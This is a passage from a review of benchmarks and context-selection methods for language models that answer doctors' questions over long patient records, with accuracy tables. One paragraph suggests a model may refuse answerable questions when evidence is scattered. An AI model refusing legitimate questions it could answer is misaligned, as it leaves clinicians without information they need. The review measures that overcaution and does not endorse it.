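2. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, turned this material into a conversation between a doctor and the patient, followed by a summary.
3. The summary went into the prompt for the next admission, so that chronic conditions would carry over.
4. The same model wrote questions with answers of at most ten words and a reference to the evidence.

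There are 17,892 questions of three types. The first example below comes from the researchers' own prompt, and the other two are invented.

- **One admission:** "which condition most likely drove the antibiotic escalation?" (Answer: worsening pneumonia.)
- **Several admissions:** Which problem brought the patient back to hospital most often?
- **No answer in the record:** Why did the doctors add an antifungal drug? (They never did.)

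A model graded the answers to the first two types. For the third, a program checked whether the reply was a recognised form of refusal.

| Model | One admission | Several admissions | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.4% | 39.9% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.8% | 31.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 44.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.0% | 23.8% | 53.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.2% | 12.9% | 64.6% |

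Every patient's record fit within GPT-5.1's window of 400,000 tokens, so truncation can't explain its drop of 48.5 points. The model is now more than a year old, and GPT-6 Astra might do much better, given its scores on MRCR. Medical training didn't help here either, as MedGemma gave fewer correct answers than Gemma 3, the general model it was built from.

Part of the drop may come from excessive caution. The larger Qwen model scored 92.3% for refusing when the record had no answer, but it did worse than the smaller one on questions about several admissions. The judge gives no credit for refusing a question that has an answer, so if the larger model often refused when the evidence was scattered, that would partly explain its low score. It would also make the 92.3% less impressive.

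The benchmark's combined score can also mislead, because a third of the questions have no answer. A program that replied "not answerable" to everything would score 33.3%, higher than six of the thirteen models.

Keyword search for the relevant admissions raised the accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on answerable questions from 33.9% to 41.3%. A memory system similar to the agents tested on MemLens reached 42.6%. Difficulty finding the right admissions therefore explained some of the errors, but most remained with either method.

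Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongMedBench*, included decisions as well as questions. Their data covers 335 patients with an average of 19.72 hospital visits and 44.91 medical events per visit, which makes almost 900 events per patient. The three groups of tasks might include questions like these, which are invented:

- **Facts:** What was the haemoglobin level at the second admission?
- **Time:** Did the kidney failure start before or after the new blood-pressure drug?
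- **Decisions:** Which test should the doctor order next?

Recent models used dates stated in the record well, but had trouble inferring the time from phrases like "two weeks after the operation". Search and memory systems helped models find information, but performance on decisions depended mostly on the immediate context. Xu and colleagues see this reliance as a weakness. It may be one, though for many hospital decisions the patient's current condition matters more than an admission from six years ago.

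A patient's record may also contain facts about other people, such as a relative's illness. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tests negation, timing and family history with 400 questions about 43 patients. A system that ignores any of these can find the right sentence and still give the wrong answer.

Unlike the results above, *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and Hu, 2026) separates the difficulty of finding the evidence from the difficulty of the question. It tested 17 models on 1,500 decisions from 976 real pregnancy records, giving them each case with only the relevant evidence, with that day's records, and with the full history up to the decision. Models did well with the evidence alone and worse with either form of the record, so extracting the evidence accounted for much of the difficulty. Accuracy also fell when records were longer and when decisions needed more complex evidence.

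Xiang and colleagues found that an early failure often predicted later ones in the same patient's history. An average score can hide this pattern, so two models with the same score could differ a lot in practice if one spread its errors over many patients and the other repeatedly failed on the same few.

### Notes and images of the same patient

No published benchmark appears to put a patient's long notes and full set of scans into one prompt, though several come close.

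*ClinLens* (2026) has the widest range of data, with notes, structured records, electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds. In its 126 data-analysis tasks, an agent identifies the relevant episodes of care, combines the data, and writes and runs an analysis. This is a researcher's job more than a doctor's, and the agent can use code to avoid reading most of the record.

*LoMeVQA* (2026) tests comparison over time. Each of its roughly 206,000 questions comes with two to five images of one patient from different dates, and the question is the only text. *MTBBench* simulates the meetings at which specialists discuss a cancer patient, and its questions draw on several kinds of data and on changes over time. Even large models often made things up and failed to reconcile conflicting evidence. *MTBBench* tests agents that can use separate tools, so it doesn't measure how well a single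 model handles everything in its context window.

A test of notes and images together would need several things that are hard to get:

1. **Linked data.** The notes and scans must belong to the same patient and have matching dates. MIMIC already allows this for chest X-rays. CT scans are harder to share, partly because software can reconstruct a face from a scan of the head.
2. **Questions that need both sources.** For the invented lung patient, a question could be whether the nodule has grown since doctors started a particular drug. The notes give the date of the drug and the scans show the nodule.
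3. **A record without the answer in words.** The radiologist's report usually gives the answer, and other doctors copy it into later notes. The simplest solution is to end the record just before the report, as Xiang and colleagues end theirs before each decision.
4. **Several versions of each prompt.** Models would get the notes alone, the images alone, both together, and only the evidence, which would separate missed scans from misread ones.
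5. **Enough expert time.** Radiologists would have to agree on each measurement. With 200 questions and a score of 75%, the margin of error is about six points either way. With 1,000 questions it is under three.

Two full CT scans take 184,800 tokens, so the images alone would exceed the longest context length in most of the general multimodal tests. The cost of running such a benchmark is therefore another obstacle, though probably a smaller one than the expert time it requires.

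### One hospital in Boston

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Wang, Ma and colleagues offer a 46-item checklist for medical benchmarks. They note that many benchmarks fall short in clinical realism, data management and safety measurement. A more specific weakness of the tests on patient records is that so many use data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

| Test | Source | Patients | What the model reads |
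|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini's needle test | MIMIC-III | 44 | original notes |
| *EHRNoteQA* | MIMIC-IV | 962 | discharge summaries |
| *MedLoCoMo* | MIMIC-IV | 100 | invented conversations |
| *LongMedBench* | MIMIC-IV | 335 | events and notes |
| *ClinicalBench* | MIMIC-IV | 43 | original notes |
| *MedAlign* | Stanford | 276 | original records |
| *ObGynLongBench* | another hospital | 976 pregnancies | original records |
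| *LongHealth* | invented | 20 | invented documents |

MIMIC's owners have removed names and other identifying details, and anyone who completes the required training and signs an agreement can apply for access. Other groups can therefore repeat studies that use MIMIC, which is difficult with a hospital's private records.

MIMIC comes largely from emergency and intensive care. *EHR-RAG* (2026) compares it with EHRSHOT, a Stanford dataset that covers general hospital care but contains no notes. Patients in EHRSHOT have 2.3 times as many events as those in MIMIC-IV, spread over 95.2 times as many encounters. An average MIMIC encounter therefore has about 41 times as many events as an average EHRSHOT encounter, perhaps partly because the two datasets define an encounter differently. A model that does well on a few hospital stays with many events each might still do badly on twenty years of short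 clinic visits.

The choice of patients further limits the evidence. *MedLoCoMo* favours patients with the most admissions, and those in *LongMedBench* also have far more than usual. Both draw on the same database, so they may well share patients. If they do, good results on both would be weaker evidence than good results on two independent tests.

### Invented text in place of records

Invented conversations are easier to share than clinical notes. Anyone can download the conversations in *MedLoCoMo*, but MIMIC restricts access to its source notes. The invented format also made it possible to link every answer to particular lines. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) also turns records into dialogues.

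*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) compares earlier benchmarks and shows a trade-off between open data and coverage of patients' histories over time. MedAlign and ER-Reason, the two it classes as using real records over time, don't have open data. LongHealth has open data but covers only part of a patient's history. Synthetic Hospital aims to offer both by using invented records checked by physicians.

*ESL-Bench* (2026) gives a different reason. In a real record, the evidence is incomplete and nobody knows for certain what caused what. If blood pressure falls after a patient starts a new drug, the drug may have worked or the patient may have started to exercise. In invented data, the makers decide the cause, so a question about it has a definite answer.

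In *MedLoCoMo*, a doctor explains the hospital stay to the patient in short, natural exchanges. These conversations leave out the tables, templates and repeatedly copied paragraphs that make real charts hard to read, but they also lack headings such as "Medications" that help a reader find information. A model could therefore do better or worse on the original records.

The researchers checked about 50 conversations and 300 questions by hand and found no errors. If the sample was random, the true error rate in the questions is probably below 1%. But they checked only whether the text was faithful to the record, so the conversations could still be unlike anything a doctor would write or say.

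### Memorisation

A model may answer correctly because the record was in its training data. Researchers have used MIMIC for years, and companies rarely publish a full list of their training data. Saab and colleagues trained the version of Med-Gemini in their needle test on chest X-rays and reports from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's records. They didn't train it on the notes used in the test, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers, but it may have learned the hospital's style.

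In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Medical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) include memorisation among the problems they found. A simple check is to ask the model the same questions without the record. If it still answers many correctly, it is using medical knowledge, guesswork or memory, and its score with the record needs to be compared with its score without it.

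New facts of the kind Fan and colleagues used prevent memorisation only until a later model trains on them. Their needles have been public since 2024, so a high score from a 2026 model is weaker evidence than the same score was in 2024. Invented conversations give partial protection, since their wording is new, but a model may have seen the records that the events come from.

### Marking by a model

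Model judges became popular because the alternatives are worse or cost more. Exact matching made Claude 3 Sonnet look incapable in MedOdyssey, and clinicians can't read tens of thousands of answers. *MedLoCoMo* uses Gemini 3 Flash to score each answer 0 or 1. It reports that several judges were tested, and that all of them agreed with each other and with human reviewers.

That agreement does not rule out marking errors. The judge receives the question, the official answer and the model's answer, but not the record. If the official reason for an admission is "pneumonia" and the model says "heart failure", the judge will mark the model wrong even when the notes support both, and so will a human who compares only the two answers. Such errors are more likely with questions about several admissions, where a pattern may have more than one fair description, so the marking could account for some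 of the gap between the two types of question.

In other tests, the judge and human experts do not always agree. In *MedMT-Bench* (2026), which uses long invented medical conversations, some with images, they agreed 91.94% of the time. Random errors by the judge would affect all models about equally and mostly leave the ranking unchanged. But if the judge favours long or confident answers, a lead of three or four points may come from style.

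## Choosing which parts of the record to include

A developer may include only part of a record because the whole record doesn't fit in the model's context, or because the model does better with less of it. Gemma 3, for example, did better on MedLoCoMo when a keyword search picked out the relevant hospital admissions. All the comparisons below used only text.

### Five options

The table shows each option applied to the invented lung patient, whose 400 notes take 280,000 tokens. The developer can use up to 7,000 tokens for the record.

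| Option | Rule | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | put the notes in order and cut off whatever doesn't fit | the first 10 notes, if the oldest come first |
| Most recent notes | start with the newest note and work backwards | the last 10 notes |
| Chosen note types or sections | include only, say, discharge summaries, or only the plan from each note | as many of those as fit |
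| Retrieval | search for the passages most relevant to the question | about 20 half-notes from any year |
| Full-context prompting | include the whole available record | nothing, because the record needs 280,000 tokens |

Truncation can remove either end of a record. In Basu's experiment, the oldest notes came first, so truncation removed the latest events. Of the options in the table, only retrieval selects parts of the record separately for each question.

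Researchers often use "full context" loosely. In several of the studies below, it means as many notes as fit in the model's window, so for the longest records the prompt contains only a large number of recent notes.

### Retrieval on one question

Suppose a doctor asks why the lung patient stopped taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the lungs. A basic retrieval system works like this:

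1. Split. Software cuts each note into two passages of 350 tokens, which makes 800 passages, and labels each with its date.
2. Embed. An embedding model, a network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, converts every passage and the question into vectors.
3. Rank. A program computes the cosine similarity between the question's vector *q* and each passage's vector *d*, which is (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|). The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
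4. Fill the budget. The program takes passages from the top of the ranking until it reaches 7,000 tokens. That allows 20 passages, or 2.5% of the record.

The language model then answers from those 20 passages, a fortieth of the record. That is enough if one of them gives the reason, but if the right passage ranks 21st, the model never receives it. This can easily happen when that passage says "amio held, new infiltrates" and dozens of medication lists spell out the drug's name.

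An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It is good at exact drug names and poor at synonyms. Hybrid retrieval runs both searches and merges the two rankings, often with this formula:

score = 1 / (60 + rank by keywords) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

The constant added to each rank is commonly 60. A passage that ranks 3rd by keywords and 10th by meaning then scores 1/63 + 1/70 = 0.030, while one that ranks 1st by keywords but is missing from the meaning list scores only 1/61 = 0.016.

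AlMannaa and colleagues add a reranking step. For each token of the question, a second model finds the most similar token in the passage, and the program adds up these similarities. This is slower than comparing one vector per passage, so it runs only on the best candidates from the first search. The program then puts the chosen passages in chronological order.

### Trends and absences

Retrieval works best when one passage contains the answer. If the doctor asks whether the patient's lung function is getting worse, the answer may be spread across ten years of breathing tests. The program scores each passage separately, so the ranking doesn't favour a spread of dates. If doctors copied the latest result into 25 notes, those copies could fill all 20 places, and the model would have only one value, which can't show a trend. A developer can reduce this problem by removing duplicates, taking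 the highest-scoring passages from each year, or reading the test results directly from the structured data.

The search can fail in a different way when a doctor asks about something that never happened. Suppose the doctor asks whether the patient has ever reacted to contrast dye, and the patient never has. The search still returns 20 passages, even if they match poorly. They might mention CT scans with contrast and a rash after penicillin, which a model could wrongly combine into a reaction to the dye. Even a correct "no" would be based on only 2.5% of the record. The developer can set a minimum similarity for the passages, but a strict minimum also rejects relevant ones with unusual wording.

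### Note types and sections

When context windows were tiny, developers had to pick a few hundred tokens from each hospital stay. In *Making the Most Out of the Limited Context Length*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested different choices on 40,000 stays from MIMIC-III. They trained ClinicalBERT (limited to 512 tokens) and Clinical-Longformer (limited to 4,096) to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model rates a patient who returned as higher risk than one who didn't.

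Discharge notes were most informative at the beginning and end, and less informative between about 20% and 50% of the way through. In nursing notes, position made little difference. Taking half the tokens from the start of a discharge note and half from the end gave ClinicalBERT an AUC of 0.849, barely above the 0.845 it reached with the start alone.

Mixing note types improved readmission prediction only at the longer token limit. Replacing part of the discharge note with a nursing note raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.019 with 4,096 tokens, but lowered it by 0.001 to 0.009 with 512. These models are now outdated, and text that helps predict readmission may not help answer a doctor's question, but the best selection probably still depends on the token limit.

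### Recent notes or retrieved passages

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, August 2025) was the first three-task comparison on real hospital stays. It used 200 stays at a US hospital for each task. Models had to list the scans done during the stay, the antibiotics for a serious infection with their dates, and the main diagnoses. The notes averaged 74,000 to 108,000 tokens per stay, so a 128,000-token prompt could usually hold all the notes from a stay.

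For retrieval, Myers and colleagues split the notes into 128-token passages and used one fixed query per task, such as "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" The top 60 passages made a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. The table gives the scores of o4-mini, one of the three models.

| Task | 8,000 tokens of recent notes | 60 retrieved passages | 64,000 tokens of recent notes | 128,000 tokens of recent notes |
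|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans (F1) | 22.2 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 77.0 |
| Names of antibiotics (F1) | 67.1 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Dates of antibiotics (overlap, 0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Main diagnoses (F1) | 41.4 | 39.8 | 41.9 | 41.3 |

The differences between tasks make sense. Scans happen throughout a stay, so the last few notes miss most of them, while a search for "X-ray, CT, MRI" finds them easily. Naming an antibiotic requires only one relevant passage, and retrieval beat the 128,000-token prompt on this task with all three models. Dating its use requires a start and an end date, which may be in different notes, and o4-mini did better on this task with longer stretches of the record. The diagnoses probably appear in nearly every late note because doctors restate them each day, so retrieval had little to add. Scores for diagnoses were low with every method, and Myers and colleagues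 suspect that the task or the scoring limits how high they can go.

Some errors came from gaps in the notes rather than from selection. For 22.4% of the antibiotics that Myers and colleagues analysed, the notes didn't contain enough information to identify the drug and its exact dates, mostly because the patient had come from another hospital. The system also missed useful information for 32% of the antibiotics when it retrieved only 20 passages.

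In 2026, Cahoon and colleagues ran a similar comparison on much longer records. Their benchmark has 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a Stanford patient. They scored nine models by fact recall, the share of the reference answer's facts that also appear in the model's answer. Retrieving 50 passages by meaning (about 50,000 tokens) matched or beat filling the context window with recent notes, and used 69% fewer tokens on average. Keyword search was less reliable.

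For one patient with a cough and breathlessness, Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked a 2019 lung function test when given the recent notes. When given retrieved passages, it reported the severe obstruction the test had found. Cahoon and colleagues say the longer prompt of recent notes also contained the test result, hidden among duplicated text.

Including the most recent notes worked worst when the evidence was old. When a question needed a fact from more than 180,000 tokens back, recall fell by 0.16 with a full window of recent notes and by 0.25 with recent notes capped at 180,000 tokens. Recall didn't drop significantly with the search methods, but they didn't remove the difficulty of combining information from several visits. Recall on questions that required this was 0.13 lower than on simpler ones with search by meaning, and 0.12 lower with recent notes.

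Even the best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 with recent notes, left out about 22% of the facts. Nearly everything in the models' output had support in the record, so a doctor would have little reason to suspect that something was missing.

### Retrieval or the whole history

AlMannaa and colleagues tested hybrid retrieval with reranking against whole note histories from the Boston hospital. One version of retrieval gave the model only the best passages, and the other gave it the full notes containing them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 32B on histories of more than 8,000 tokens. For each version, it gives the best score from three settings. A model judge scored the open answers out of 100.

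| Type of question | Whole history | Retrieved passages | Full notes around the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one note, open answer | 50.3 | 60.5 | 55.1 |
| Answer across discharge summaries, open answer | 62.5 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Answer across discharge summaries, multiple choice | 89.8 | 81.0 | 91.7 |

Retrieval did better on all three, but taking the best of several settings exaggerates its advantage. With the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, every setting that retrieved only passages scored below using the whole history on open questions across discharge summaries. Retrieving full notes helped on these questions, perhaps because a passage can be cut off from the sentence that identifies its admission.

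AlMannaa and colleagues then divided 185 of the questions about discharge summaries by type. On 41 questions about changes over time, the whole history gave the better answer 22 times and retrieval 15 times. This small gap could be due to chance, but a manual check of ten such questions also favored the whole history, seven to three. Retrieval did better on questions about a patient's status or discharge instructions, 29 to 13, and the two methods tied on questions about specific facts. Only four questions concerned missing information, too few to support a conclusion.

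On the German myeloma records, more careful retrieval did about as well as full context. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, for every method and measured agreement with specialists on 469 questions. Agreement was 71.5% with a single search and 75.8% with full context. It was 75.4% when the system rewrote the question, searched by keyword and meaning, reranked the results and searched again if necessary.

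An agent that planned its searches, filtered notes by type and date, and followed written instructions for each kind of question scored 79.6%. On questions that required applying clinical criteria to many documents, it scored 65.1%, compared with 48.9% to 55.7% for the other methods. Removing the instructions lowered the agent's score by 3.0 points, while removing any other single part lowered it by at most 0.4. Haematologists at the same hospital had helped write the questions, so the instructions may have suited those questions unusually well.

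The agent that Cahoon and colleagues tested did worse than search by meaning and, with both Claude models, worse than using recent notes. It could search only by keyword and had no such instructions. Agents vary too much in design for either result to settle whether they are worth using.

### How much history helps

Two studies directly varied the amount of history. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) had small open-weight models write the assessment and plan in a daily progress note, where the doctor gives diagnoses and next steps. The models received the day's structured data alone, with the previous day's note, or with all earlier notes from the stay.

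The previous day's note brought nearly all the benefit. Llama 3 8B's average score rose from 36.8 to 52.9 with that note, then slipped to 52.1 with all the notes. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 36.4 to 44.2 with the previous day's note and to 44.7 with all the notes. Some of the longest inputs exceeded Llama's 8,000-token window, which could explain its slight decline, but the inputs fit easily within Qwen's window and it still gained only half a point from the additional notes. The scoring also favours the previous day's note because it rewards similarity to what the doctor wrote, and doctors often copy from the day before.

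Retrieval raised Qwen's score with all the notes to 47.5 and lowered Llama's to 44.0. Qwen took 18 to 20 minutes per note with retrieval and about 10 without it, so retrieval doesn't save time on inputs this short. An emergency physician compared ten pairs of discharge summaries by Qwen and found slightly fewer invented details with retrieval. With or without retrieval, Qwen kept treating diagnoses as current after doctors had ruled them out.

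More text helped in *CliCARE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a system that turns cancer records into timelines and matches them to treatment guidelines. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with limits of 2,000, 8,000 and 20,000 tokens and compared the resulting summaries and recommendations in pairs. On Chinese hospital records, the 8,000-token version won 46% of its comparisons with the 2,000-token version. The 20,000-token version won 36% of its comparisons with the 8,000-token version, lost 30% and tied the rest. In the same comparison on MIMIC-IV records, it won 44% and lost 34%.

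The comparison between 8,000 and 20,000 tokens is weak evidence. With 200 patients in the test set, 36% against 30% means about 72 wins against 60. Most of the records were also too short to need the larger limit, since even the longest third of the Chinese records averaged 9,411 tokens. The experiment gives some reason not to cut a 9,000-token record down to 2,000, but it can't show whether a model benefits from 280,000 tokens.

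### Five strategies on the same questions

In October 2026, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, compared five strategies on 1,000 MedLoCoMo questions. They used four open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. One strategy gave the model the full history, up to its window. The others had a budget of 7,000 tokens:

- the latest admissions, unedited
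- passages retrieved by meaning
- short facts that a small model had extracted from each admission, also retrieved by meaning
- a mixture of those passages and facts

The history consists of invented conversations. 286 of the questions rest on a false premise, and the correct response to these is to say that the record has no answer. The table shows average accuracy with and without Mistral 7B.

| What the model received | Answerable, four models | Answerable, without Mistral | Unanswerable, four models | Unanswerable, without Mistral |
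|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 44.8% | 57.4% | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| Latest admissions | 44.3% | 40.2% | 30.7% | 21.2% |
| Retrieved passages | 61.9% | 60.0% | 28.7% | 22.0% |
| Extracted facts | 50.2% | 47.7% | 33.5% | 23.9% |
| Passages and facts | 63.1% | 61.8% | 30.9% | 25.4% |

Mistral produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 full-history prompts, and Akinrele and colleagues counted the failures as wrong. On answerable questions, retrieving passages and facts beat using the full history by 18.3 points, but by only 4.4 points when Mistral is excluded. For GLM-4 9B and Llama 3.2 3B, whose 128,000-token windows could hold most of the histories, the lead is only about two points. Still, retrieval gave these two models about the same accuracy with far fewer tokens.

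The distance between the evidence and the end of the record affected scores most when the model had only the latest admissions. The table measures this distance in admissions. The last column gives the best retrieval score, which came from passages alone for Mistral and from passages and facts for the other models.

| Model | Latest admissions, evidence 0–2 back | Latest admissions, evidence 21 or more back | Retrieval, evidence 21 or more back |
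|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 83.8% | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| GLM-4 9B | 83.8% | 39.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3% | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.9% | 53.8% | 62.8% |

About six admissions fit in 7,000 tokens by the study's estimate, so the recent-admissions prompt didn't include evidence from 21 admissions back. The models still correctly answered 32% to 54% of the questions that relied on that evidence. They may have guessed well, or later admissions may have repeated the information. Either would also raise the scores for retrieval.

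Judging by the percentages in the first column, only a few dozen questions had such recent evidence. In a regression, Llama was the only model whose accuracy fell significantly faster with distance when given the latest admissions than when given retrieved passages. But a straight-line trend fits the latest-admissions strategy poorly, because once an admission is outside the budget, how far outside makes no difference.

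The token counts are uncertain too. Akinrele and colleagues estimate an average of 35,073 tokens per patient, less than half the 74,512 that the benchmark's makers reported. If Akinrele and colleagues undercounted by the same factor throughout, the 7,000-token budget was really about 15,000 tokens. Long histories would also have overflowed Mistral's 32,000-token window by more than the software calculated. That might explain some of the failures, although Qwen had the same window and no comparable problem.

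### Questions the record can't answer

With the full history, the four models recognised on average only 14.8% of the unanswerable questions. With extracted facts they recognised 33.5%, though much of that was due to Mistral's 62.2%. For the other three models, passages and facts together worked slightly better than facts alone.

A model can score high on abstention just because it lacks information. Mistral handled unanswerable questions better with extracted facts than with retrieved passages, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 67.4% to 57.6%. With extracted facts, Qwen3 8B recognised 37.1% of the false premises about a single admission but none of the 143 that spanned several admissions.

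The choice of model probably matters more than the choice of strategy. In MedLoCoMo's own tests, GPT-5.1 read entire histories and correctly refused 90.2% of the unanswerable questions. The prompts and judges differed, but those differences alone can't explain a gap of about 75 points. A hospital whose small model invents answers should try a better model before rebuilding its search system.

### Send everything or select

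The best argument for sending the whole record is that the model can't use a fact that the search left out. A complete record also keeps together the dated entries needed to see a trend, and makes it possible to justify answering "no" when asked whether something is in the record. Models have quickly become better at using long inputs, and much of the evidence for retrieval comes from small or old models. GPT-6 Astra did almost perfectly on MRCR, whereas most of the models tested by Akinrele and colleagues were small enough to fit on a gaming computer.

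One reason to select parts of a record is that some records exceed every model's context window, such as the Stanford chart with evidence 7.2 million tokens back. Selection can also remove copied text that might distract the model, and it leaves room for scans. It makes answers easier to check, too. In Akinrele and colleagues' study, 87.5% of responses based on retrieved passages cited an admission that the software could identify, compared with 44.9% of those based on the full history. The cited admissions were also correct more often.

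Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they tested:

- Model. Search by meaning raised recall by 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in Cahoon and colleagues' test, but by only 0.03 for GPT 5.4 Nano. The small models in Akinrele and colleagues' study gained little once they could take in most of the history.
- Task. Retrieval did well at listing scans and naming drugs. Longer stretches of the record had the edge in dating treatments and following changes.
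- Retriever. On the myeloma records, better searching closed nearly the whole gap between a single search and full context. On AlMannaa and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, returning full notes instead of fragments turned a loss into a narrow win.

If the model is strong and the whole record fits in its context window, sending everything is a reasonable default, especially for questions about trends or about what the record doesn't contain. If the model is small or the record doesn't fit, retrieval is usually better than sending only recent notes. The developer should still add the latest notes to what is retrieved, because a search for "amiodarone" may not return this morning's potassium level, and the doctor may need both.

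### Choosing earlier scans

Software can select images as well as text. A scan's file normally records its date, type and body part, so a program can pick the latest chest CT and the last one before a particular drug was started. It can also search the radiology reports for "nodule", fetch the matching scans and go to the relevant slice if the radiologist gave its number. Alignment software can then find the same level of the chest in an earlier CT. Ten slices from each of two CTs would take 6,160 tokens by OpenAI's formula, a thirtieth of the total for both full scans.

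A program could also search the images with a CLIP-style model, though the one Sun and colleagues trained was poor at matching full reports to chest X-rays. Choosing among one patient's scans should be easier because there are few of them, but they may also look more alike.

None of the comparisons above tested any of these methods. LoMeVQA supplies the images with the question, so a high score on it wouldn't show that software can find the right scans in a record.

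Searching the reports can miss a scan that matters. If the 2019 CT report doesn't mention a nodule, a search for "nodule" will skip that scan, although the doctor needs it to know whether a nodule seen now is new. A rule based on date and body part would still include it.

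## Shortening the record before the model reads it

Retrieval gives the model a few passages in their original wording. A developer can instead shorten the record so that something from every year fits in the prompt. Most shortening happens before anyone asks a question, so nobody yet knows which details will matter.

### One finding through five methods

Suppose the invented lung patient's eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, was 74, 69, 63, 58 and 52 at five yearly visits. No single drop looks alarming, but the total loss is 30% in four years. At the third visit, a doctor wrote that ibuprofen was the likely cause of the decline.

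A written summary is usually the shortest version of the record. A language model condenses the record to, say, 500 tokens, and later prompts use the summary in place of the notes. It might cover the kidneys in one line, such as "chronic kidney disease, latest eGFR 52". Adding "declining" would preserve the trend, but only if the summarizing model detects it. The summary would probably omit the earlier values and the ibuprofen.

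To build a structured timeline, software takes dates, results, diagnoses and drugs from the structured data and writes one entry per visit. The timeline keeps all five eGFR readings in order but omits the remark about ibuprofen, which appears only in the text of a note. A timeline that lists only abnormal results could also omit the first three readings, because laboratories often flag an eGFR only when it is below 60.

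In a memory system, a model extracts short facts such as "eGFR 63 in March 2023", and software searches the stored facts when someone asks a question. Even if all five readings are stored, a search that returns only five facts will miss at least one reading if it also returns a fact about kidney stones. Some systems also replace an old fact with its newer version, which works for a change of address but removes the earlier readings needed to show a trend.

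If the record is too long even for the model that shortens it, the developer can split it into chunks, have the model process each one, and merge the results. With chunks of 20,000 tokens, the patient's 280,000 tokens of notes make 14 chunks, and partial summaries of 500 tokens each reduce the input to the final step to 7,000 tokens. This method can miss a trend because each chunk looks unremarkable alone. If the five eGFR readings fall in five different chunks and the model writes "kidney function stable" in each partial summary, the merge can't recover the decline. The method is safer when the model has the question before it processes the chunks, because it can then copy out every eGFR it finds, but it has to process the whole record again for each new question.

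Removing copied text discards the least information. At the Pennsylvania rate of duplication, it would cut the patient's notes to between 110,000 and 140,000 tokens. The five readings and the first mention of ibuprofen survive because each is new text. However, a program that also deletes near-copies may delete a progress note in which only the eGFR has changed. Repetition can also be informative, since a drug that appears in thirty medication lists in a row is more likely to be in use than one that appears once. Keeping the first copy with the dates of its repeats would preserve this information and add only a few tokens.

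### Eight versions of the same history

*ClinTraceBench*, a text-only benchmark, compares three of these methods (summaries, timelines and memory systems) with retrieval and full context. It uses structured MIMIC-IV data on 385 patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease or coronary artery disease, whose histories a language model turned into dialogues between patient and clinician. The study tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 6,271 questions, with eight versions of each history. Two versions came from the memory systems Mem0, which stores short facts, and A-Mem, which stores small notes.

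| What the model received | Tokens per question | All questions | Laboratory values | Trends | Treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 5,900 | 63–71% | 81% | 36% | 93% |
| Five retrieved visits | 3,200 | 60–70% | 78% | 37% | 91% |
| Timeline | 5,500 | 58–60% | 90% | 30% | 61% |
| Mem0 | 1,000 | 52–56% | 51% | 34% | 64% |
| A-Mem | 1,900 | 51–55% | 46% | 35% | 58% |
| 500-token summary | 750 | 46–50% | 36% | 31% | 45% |
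| Last visit only | 850 | 42–47% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| Nothing | 80 | 8–33% | 0% | 20% | 18% |

(The "all questions" column gives the range across the four models, and the last three columns give their average. Token counts are for DeepSeek-V3.)

Timelines scored 8 to 11 points higher than the full dialogue on laboratory values with every model, probably because each value appears next to its date with little text around it. They scored much lower on treatments. They also used only 7% fewer tokens, because the dialogues came from structured data. Real charts contain pages of prose, so converting them to timelines would save far more.

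The kidney example is a trend question, and no version handled those well. *ClinTraceBench* attributes part of the difficulty to shortening, which discards the values from individual visits. But on trends, both memory systems scored within about two points of the full dialogue. A single visit can't show a trend, yet a model given only the last visit scored about the same as one given the timeline, so many of the correct answers may be guesses. The questions are also harder because the model has to give both a direction and a size ("decreased; weak"). A developer who needs a trend would do better to have a program calculate it. For the lung patient, a straight line through the five readings falls by 5.5 a year, which takes a dozen tokens to state.

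Switching to a cheaper model saved almost as much money as shortening did, without lowering the score. Sonnet 4.6 with full dialogues cost about $106 for all the questions and scored 70%. Using summaries instead cut the cost to $20.78 but lowered the score to 46%. Haiku 4.5 with full dialogues cost $25.76 and scored 71%. In a check on 20 patients, doubling the summary limit to 1,000 tokens lowered overall accuracy for three of the four models.

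About a quarter of the questions are about facts that the dialogue doesn't contain. The marking program didn't recognize wordy refusals to these questions, such as "no sodium value was reported on that date", which lowered the score for timelines more than for full dialogues. With more lenient marking, correct refusals rose from 53.5% to 79.1% for timelines and from 76.3% to 83.8% for full dialogues. That would put timelines about five points behind full dialogues over all questions, instead of nine.

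### The missing attribution

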